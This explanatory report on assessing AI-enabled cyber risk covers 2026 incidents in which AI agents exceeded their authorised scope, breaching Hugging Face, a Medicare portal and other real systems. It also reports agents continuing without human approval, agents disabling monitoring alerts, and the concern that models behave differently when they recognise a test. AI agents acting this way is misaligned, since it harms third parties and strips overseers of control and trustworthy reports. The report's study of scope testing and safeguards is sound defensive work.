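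Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders than which side it favours overall. An assessor also has to ask how the shift differs between defenders, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose AI lowers the success rate of attacks against well-defended companies from 10% to 2%, but raises it against companies that are slow to install fixes from 10% to 25%. If attackers divide their attempts equally, the average success rate rises to 13.5%. If they notice the difference and attack only the slow companies, it rises to 25%, and the improvement at the others prevents no attacks overall. The strongest case for a defender's advantage therefore concerns organisations that can use the tools and install fixes quickly, and little can be inferred from it about a hospital with four IT staff.

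### Common errors in estimates

Some reports give a result without a baseline. If 80% of novices complete an attack with a model's help and 75% complete it without help, the model raises the success rate by only 5 percentage points. Baselines also go out of date as other models improve and defenders change their systems.

Others wrongly treat a benchmark score as the chance that an attack will succeed. The best agent in the SaferAI study solved 12.5% of BountyBench. If an assessor put that figure in place of the 60% chance of getting in, the model would appear to make criminals much less likely to get in. Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of what attackers face, and attackers can fall back on their own skills when the model fails. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts what a score implied for each step, although the experts' answers were still judgements.

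Running thousands of simulations on experts' judgements can make the results look like measurements. The simulations show what follows from those judgements but can't make them more accurate. The underlying data can also be extremely poor. In earlier work, Lohn found that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differed by a factor of a million.

An assessor can reduce the harm from wrong estimates by stating where each number came from and checking which ones could change the decision. In the invented example, cheaper attempts add $300 million a year if defenders gain nothing and $100 million if they halve the success rate. If the developer would restrict the model in both cases, a better estimate of the defenders' gain would be of little use. If it would restrict the model only above $200 million, that gain is the number to measure first.

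## Testing whether an agent keeps to authorised systems

The estimates so far assume that somebody wants to do harm. But an agent can also exceed its scope during an innocent task, and neither refusals nor vetting the developer's customers will help against this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* therefore lists two separate dangers: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action.

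A model can be good at keeping to authorised systems but bad at refusing harmful requests, or the reverse. For example, a model that refuses almost nothing can be reasonably safe for a trustworthy security team to use if it keeps to the systems they name.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents at several organisations went beyond their test environments and acted on other people's systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to security benchmarks.

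Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind the breach had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier.

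A breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

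The dates below come mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
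| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found the breach only by searching old runs, so a developer that hasn't done such a search can't say much about how often its agents have broken into systems.

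The Medicare case also suggests that tests should include ordinary tasks as well as hacking exercises. The agent in that case had been given an ordinary research question, although it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

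*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case at the testing company Irregular in which a model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of the exercise's fictional target. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July and found no impact beyond the site's own data. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs, which OpenAI didn't name.

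### Lawsuits and official responses

In late September the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. It wants a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

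California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

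The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that 80 losses of control needn't mean 80 successful attacks. The gap between the two numbers is still a good reason not to rank developers by how many incidents they disclose, because a company that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither.

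The Australian government set up a taskforce and is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. OpenAI also paused some training and held back a model, but only after the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

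### AISI's 122 runs

AISI also had an incident, and it published the number of runs, so outsiders can calculate rates. In July 2026 it tested seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

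The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the public does not use these models under the same conditions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
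|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Counting runs is better than counting actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs weren't independent either, because some agents found and used accounts or other material that earlier agents had left online. Sol's only out-of-scope run used something that another developer's agent had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the scope.

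The lack of violations by the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that went outside its authorised scope in 20% of runs would still have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without a violation (0.8^9).

### How to measure scope

To measure how often an agent goes outside its authorised scope, testers have to give it a reason to do so where it can't hurt anyone. They build a simulated network with no outside connection, give the agent a task and state which systems it may use. They also include a system that the agent can reach and that would help with the task but is off limits, such as a server that seems to hold the answers. They then run the task many times and count the runs in which the agent attacks the forbidden system.

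OpenAI built a test of this kind, the ExploitGym honeypot, after the Hugging Face breach. As noze explains, it measures whether a model goes beyond its scope when its task is difficult or impossible. The difficulty matters because an agent that can easily finish its task by permitted means has little reason to go beyond its scope, so almost any model would look well behaved on a test with only easy tasks.

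Testers have to decide what counts as a violation, and they should count separately the cases where an agent looks at a forbidden system, tries to break in, and succeeds. They should also record what the agent does after asking for permission, because a test that treats asking as compliance will miss an agent that goes ahead without approval. In simulated tests by independent evaluators, GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked a human for approval, received none and continued anyway, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

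The count can't be more accurate than the records it is based on. According to the Associated Press, California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Testers therefore need logs that the agent can't access.

### Why the published rates can't be compared

AISI has also used simulations to test whether agents carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody requested, tampering with software that others will install. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). On OpenAI's honeypot, GPT-6 Cyber left the forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests, according to Help Net Security. Its predecessor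 broke the rule in 5.51% of runs, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

| Test | Model | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's measure of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| AISI's runs of July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 2.9% |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% |
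| AISI's supply-chain simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Exploiting an out-of-scope service | 5.51% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-6 Cyber | Exploiting an out-of-scope service | 0.07% |

The cheating figure comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which also reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The table shows three different rates for Sol, so the choice of test evidently greatly affects the measured rate.

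Astra's rate is about 400 times that of GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training. This doesn't show that the training made the model 400 times safer, because AISI counted completed attacks on shared software, while OpenAI counted the exploitation of one forbidden service. The tasks and the incentives to break scope also differed, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. OpenAI also ran the honeypot test on its own model, after training that model on a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The model may have learned to keep to its scope in general, or only in situations like that simulation.

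Even when Astra and Sol are tested in the same simulation, their rates of completed attacks don't show which model is more inclined to attack, because completing an attack takes skill as well as an attempt. This may explain why AISI's result seems to contradict Astra's system card, in which OpenAI states that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Sol would then complete the attack in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, close to AISI's figures, although both were equally inclined to attack. Comparing how often each model attempts the attack would show which has the worse tendency, though the rate of completed attacks is still what matters to the owners of the software.

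### What a rate of 0.07% means

A violation rate of 0.07% sounds negligible, but developers run agents a great many times. If the rate applied to every run:

- 100,000 × 0.0007 = 70 violations in 100,000 runs
- 1 − 0.9993^1,000 = a 50% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs

At the older model's rate of 5.51%, 100,000 runs would produce 5,510 violations. The improvement is large, but 70 break-ins would still be serious for the owners of the affected systems.

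The true number could be much lower, because every honeypot run presents the agent with a tempting target. If only one in 100 ordinary runs did so, the expected number of violations in 100,000 runs would be 0.7. The true number could also be higher, since real networks contain temptations the testers didn't think of, and a long task gives an agent more opportunities than a short one.

Violations can also cluster, as attacks on a shared flaw do. All 70 violations might belong to one incident in which copies of an agent receive the same impossible task and find the same way around it. This is realistic, since the independent review by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

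The 0.07% is itself uncertain. A test needs at least about 1,430 runs for a single violation to give a rate that low. If the test had one violation in 1,430 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2 to 390 violations per 100,000 runs. A larger test would narrow that range.

With OpenAI's deployment safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's compliance rose to 100%, but its true violation rate could still be above zero. When a test finds no violations in n independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the rate could still be as high as 300 in 100,000, and it takes about 300,000 such runs to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a test of that size found no violations, the true rate could still be as high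 as about five in 100,000.

Repeating a test more times helps only if the test resembles actual use. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI still worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently, so it tries to make its tests realistic. Customers also write vaguer instructions than testers do. For example, a user who says "get this working by tonight" may not mention which systems are off limits.

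### Faulty tests or a faulty model

Developers can prevent most of the incidents by fixing their test environments if careless testing was the main cause. But if the models tend to treat other people's systems as means to an end, similar incidents will also happen in ordinary use.

The Irregular case was mostly a testing mistake. The model had good reason to treat the website as part of the exercise. AISI's set-up was also partly to blame for its incident. In some runs a flawed prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope, and AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent in that case "wasn't trying to break things".

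Carreira's remark doesn't rule out a faulty model, though, because an agent can do damage without intending to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", meaning that the agent fulfils a request in a way nobody wanted. AISI's agents sometimes went outside their scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The Medicare agent continued after the portal had denied it access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

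The evidence so far fits a mixture of two explanations: weak test environments and models that tend to leave their authorised scope. Weak environments explain why the agents could reach real systems, but not why some of them used that access to attack. California's argument doesn't depend on choosing between the two. If OpenAI knew that its models tended to leave their scope, testing them in a weak environment was more reckless.

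Experiments could show how much each cause contributes. Testers could run one model on the same simulated network, with the boundary either stated or left out and the task either solvable or impossible. Suppose the model goes beyond its authorised systems in 20% of runs when the task is impossible and the boundary is left out. If stating the boundary cuts the rate to 1%, poor instructions caused most of the violations, but if the rate only falls to 18%, the model is breaking a limit in its instructions.

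Testers could also change only the model. AISI's runs are a rough version of this, and the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that the model matters. The evidence would be stronger if each model had received the same mix of sound and flawed prompts, and if no agent could have found what another had left behind.

It is harder to find out whether an agent believed its target was real. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood they were acting in the real world. Testers could make some simulated targets look like part of an exercise and others look like a stranger's business. If the agent attacks only the first kind, it was probably mistaken about what was real. If it attacks both equally often, such a mistake doesn't explain its behaviour. The worst case would be an agent that behaves well only when the situation looks like a test, because its test results would understate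 the danger.

### What an evaluator owes third parties

The owner of a website never agreed to take part in somebody else's test. AISI and OpenAI have both listed practices they intend to change or review, and the incidents suggest several more. Before a test, an evaluator should:

1. Write down which systems the agent may touch, and tell the agent, including how it may use the internet.
2. Block everything else by technical means, and allow internet access only if someone has justified it for that particular test.
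3. Check that the names and addresses of fictional targets don't belong to anyone, and that the agent can solve the task within its scope.
4. Keep working passwords and keys for real systems out of the agent's reach.
5. Monitor the run as it happens and set conditions that stop it automatically.
6. Decide who will contact outsiders if something goes wrong, and how.

Detecting a violation is of limited use if the run continues. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot, but that people took another two hours to stop the run.

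After a violation, the evaluator should:

1. Stop related runs and preserve their records.
2. Tell the affected owners promptly what the agent read, changed or left behind, even if the investigation isn't finished.
3. Help them remove files and accounts and replace any exposed passwords.
4. Search earlier runs for similar behaviour.
5. Publish what happened, leaving out details that would help attackers, and let independent reviewers examine the whole relevant period.

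It is easy to satisfy the last point in name only. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had appeared in May, so that review couldn't explain how OpenAI had missed it for so long.

Notification can also fail if nobody checks that it arrived. OpenAI's email to Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. An evaluator that has broken into a government system should telephone the agency's security team and keep trying until someone confirms receiving the report.

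## Checking the assessment against real attacks

An assessment predicts who will use a model in attacks, which stages the model will help with and what will still limit the attackers. Security companies, AI developers and governments investigate real attacks, and their findings (threat intelligence) can show whether the predictions were right. The findings often come late and cover only some attacks, but they describe people who chose their own targets and methods, and no simulated network can reproduce those choices.

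### Comparing a threat model with an incident

For each incident, the assessor compares the attackers, the stages where AI helped and the remaining obstacles with those in the threat model. In the hospital example, the assessor expected a model to save a criminal group's two skilled members time after the break-in. Evidence that a similar group got through a network in two days instead of ten would confirm that prediction, but evidence of gangs using AI to write ransom notes would not, however many did it.

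A lack of cases is harder to interpret, because attackers need time to adopt a new model and investigators need time to publish. It helps to write down beforehand what should happen if the assessment is right, and by when. One such prediction is that within a year investigators will report a ransomware case in which an agent did most of the work inside the network. Without a prediction like this, almost any news about AI and hacking can seem to support the assessment.

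### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign against about 30 organisations that is still one of the best-documented cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

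People chose the targets, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions. Anthropic corrected that announcement, which at first said the agent made thousands of requests per second. The agent made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

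Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. If people do the rest, one person can do the work of five to ten. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly estimated that the work would have taken about ten people without the agent. But according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein also said that the hardest part was building the software around the model, which people did. The 80% to 90% estimate doesn't seem to include this preparation, so it is a poor guide to how easily a less capable group could do the same.

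The agent's invented results were another obstacle. They included passwords that didn't work and public information that it presented as secret discoveries.

The attackers were a well-resourced state group, the kind of user that many developers' thresholds leave out. The agent needed the least supervision when collecting and sorting stolen data, a stage that few benchmarks covered. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank memo, points out that recent evaluations had found only limited autonomous attack abilities. The real campaign therefore went somewhat further than the tests suggested. One likely reason is that the attackers had a custom harness and people to correct the agent, which many tests lack.

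### What outsiders could not check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that defenders can look for in their own records. Toby Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations couldn't use the report to find out whether they were victims too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Beaumont also said that the attackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them.

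Private sharing helps the firms that receive the indicators, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account of what the agent did. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. Her objection is the most important one for an assessor because an estimate of added risk needs a baseline. Anthropic had records of the agent's actions, so its report is good evidence that an agent took part in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence that the campaign did more damage than the same group would have done with ordinary tools.

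### A zero-day exploit probably written with AI

In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit got past the second login step of a popular administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says its discovery may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too.

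Google had "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence it published is mostly about the code's style. The script had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a textbook layout, all typical of a language model's output. It also contained an invented severity score for a flaw that nobody had catalogued yet.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but they don't show that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that language models are good at noticing and older automated tools tend to miss. That makes it more plausible that a model found it, but people find such flaws too. Google may have more evidence than it published.

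Attribution by style will also miss cases, because criminals can delete the comments and rewrite the layout. Google doesn't think the criminals used its model, Gemini, and doesn't say which model they used.

The planned attack fits the prediction that people who already know how to exploit unknown flaws will benefit first. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Help Net Security that criminals benefit most from using a zero-day quickly and widely, because extortion forces them to keep changing targets. Harm from criminal zero-days is therefore likely to come in bursts, with many victims at once.

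The attackers Google observed mostly used models for research and technical help, as other users do. But one North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This supports the prediction that models make exploiting n-days less work.

### Why rising counts do not prove that AI is the cause

Google's later study covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as Help Net Security reports. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, or 0.23% of the flaws disclosed, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It also gives separate figures for flaws it rates "High Risk", and subtracting them from the totals shows where the growth came from.

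| Exploited flaws | 2025 | Per month | January to August 2026 | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Risk | 28 | 2.3 | 75 | 9.4 |
| All others | 99 | 8.3 | 66 | 8.3 |
| Total | 127 | 10.6 | 141 | 17.6 |

The whole increase came from High Risk flaws. The severity of AI-discovered flaws doesn't explain it. Google found these flaws more serious than others, but only because more of them were medium risk instead of low. It rated 39% of them low and 58% medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the rest, which leaves about 3% of each group for anything higher.

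Disclosures and attacks could also both rise without attackers using any AI. If researchers publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles. Attackers exploited about one in 379 of the 48,150 flaws counted for 2025, so the share hasn't grown. This comparison is rough because it combines two sources and attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws.

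Google Threat Intelligence Group says that it counts only the exploitation it tracks and that its numbers change as people discover past incidents. Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, fewer than the record of 100 in an earlier year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 132. Something has probably changed, but we can't tell what it is from the total.

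An AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Even this isn't evidence that the attackers used AI, because the agent worked for the defenders and people were writing exploits for newly published flaws within days long before such agents existed. Investigators could learn more by comparing the time from disclosure to exploitation in attacks known to involve agents with the time in other attacks.

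### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect AI models to hacking tools. It had responded to many incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name the agencies, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk.

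CISA says these frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, but let attackers work faster and attack more organisations. This supports the view that a large part of the danger comes from attempts taking less effort. CISA's account doesn't fit well with the AI-based estimates in the SaferAI study, in which the number of attempts per group was never the main cause of added risk.

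On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Its developer released it in July, and criminals and spies were using it by August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI also linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

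ARTEX can work with many models, including Claude and GPT. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed. The FBI says this is because these models are capable and cheap and show no obvious safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Threat models should therefore include attackers who choose a cheap model with weak safeguards over the most capable one.

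The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but many of the users identified so far are not novices. Microsoft named four Chinese and two North Korean groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). In the same article, the Cloud Security Alliance says criminals with few resources have also used ARTEX for complex attacks. An assessor would need to know what those criminals could do before they used ARTEX, which public accounts rarely include.

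Nobody knows how widely attackers use ARTEX. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of which were open to the public at the time. This count may miss installations behind firewalls and may include some that belong to people testing their own systems.

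The security company CloudSEK says that a group linked to Kazakhstan also used an AI agent, built with the open-source framework Hermes, to steal more than 2,000 documents related to Tajikistan's national security. Reuters reported this on 11 November, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*. People gave the agent instructions, and it planned steps, wrote programs and recorded the results. As with GTG-1002, the attackers wanted documents and supervised the agent instead of issuing every command themselves.

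### Attempts and intrusions at ConnectWise

ConnectWise makes software that IT companies use to manage their customers' systems. In October 2026 intruders obtained credentials belonging to some of its cloud applications and used them against its customers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX. China regularly denies carrying out or condoning such attacks.

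Most reports cite 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate accounts in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to more than 2,250 of them, but CyberScoop quoted the company as saying "to reach", according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). Three weeks later, the FBI's notice described a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which makes a count of attempts sound like a count of break-ins.

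The security company Huntress published narrower counts, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*:

| What the number counts | Tenants |
|---|---|
| The group tried to sign in (Microsoft) | More than 2,250 |
| Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address by 17 October | Almost 1,000 |
| Those sign-ins succeeded | More than 300 |
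| Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by 16 October | 162 |
| The attackers stole data | Unknown |

Compromising more than 300 tenants is still serious, but Microsoft notes that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers read or copied anything.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of "a script working from a target list", and a conventional program could do that. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got the credentials that made the attack possible.

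Ordinary defences stopped another part of the campaign. The same group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and every attempt failed. Automatic lockouts, which limit the number of guesses however fast an agent can make them, blocked almost 98% of the attempts.

Reports of a second ARTEX case show the same confusion between targets and victims. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both articles cite the security company CrowdStrike. The figures may cover different periods, but until somebody explains the difference, nine is the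 safer minimum for the number of organisations compromised.

### Extortion and attacks on utilities

Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, says none of the extortion incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. The team counted about 1,500 extortion cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which draws on a Financial Times analysis.

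Extortion cases grew by an average of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, 2026 would have about 9,700 cases, and the pace of the first nine months would produce 10,000. AI has therefore not visibly accelerated extortion so far. But attackers may already have used AI during the earlier growth, and ARTEX appeared only in July. The number of active groups rose from 33 in 2020 to 114 in 2025, while cases per group rose only from about 45 to 62, so the growth came more from new groups than from more cases per group.

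Van der Walt's statement rules out less than it seems to. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which one attacker used AI agents for everything from reconnaissance to extortion and finished in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that a human crew would take about two weeks, according to Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026). A person still ran the operation, so it might not count as fully automated, but it is close to what the hospital's threat model predicted. Assessors should ask how much human time an attack took, because an attack can take very little without being fully automated.

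In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked water systems in the United States. The attacks affected water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days without affecting the national supply. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, gives no direct evidence that AI played a part in any of these intrusions.

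AI is indirectly linked to the water attacks. US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of industrial controller that had played a key role in those attacks. Anomali's *When AI Meets Industrial Control Systems* presents this as the start of a dangerous new phase, though Anomali sells threat intelligence. The warning makes AI involvement more likely, but it doesn't show that the script caused the trouble in a particular town, or that the attackers, who had studied such equipment for years, would have failed without it.

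The script fits the prediction that models mainly help such attackers understand unfamiliar equipment. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain the devices or study their manuals. Laboratory results on simulated plants show a model could do more than help attackers understand equipment, but they can't show what happened in the water attacks.

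### Who collects the evidence

Each source of evidence sees a different part of an attack:

| Evidence that AI took part | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own records | GTG-1002 | Cover only that developer's models; outsiders can't check them |
| An attacker's exposed server | Some ARTEX installations | Reveals only careless attackers |
| The style of the code | Google's zero-day | Doesn't show who found the flaw |
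| The speed of the attack | ConnectWise | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Rising numbers of attacks | Google's yearly counts | Many other possible causes |

Developers can see in detail how people use their models, but only on their own services. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised the model's work rather than by their technical skill. The GTG-1002 case supports this. However, the study can't include users whom Anthropic failed to catch, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice.

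Victims usually see only the traffic and the damage, so they may not know whether an agent, a script or a person sent a command. An attacker who only asked a chatbot for advice leaves no sign of it on the victim's network. Some victims also keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation. These gaps make AI use look rarer than it is. But agents tend to be noisy, so defenders may notice them more often than careful human intruders, which would make AI use look more common among detected attacks.

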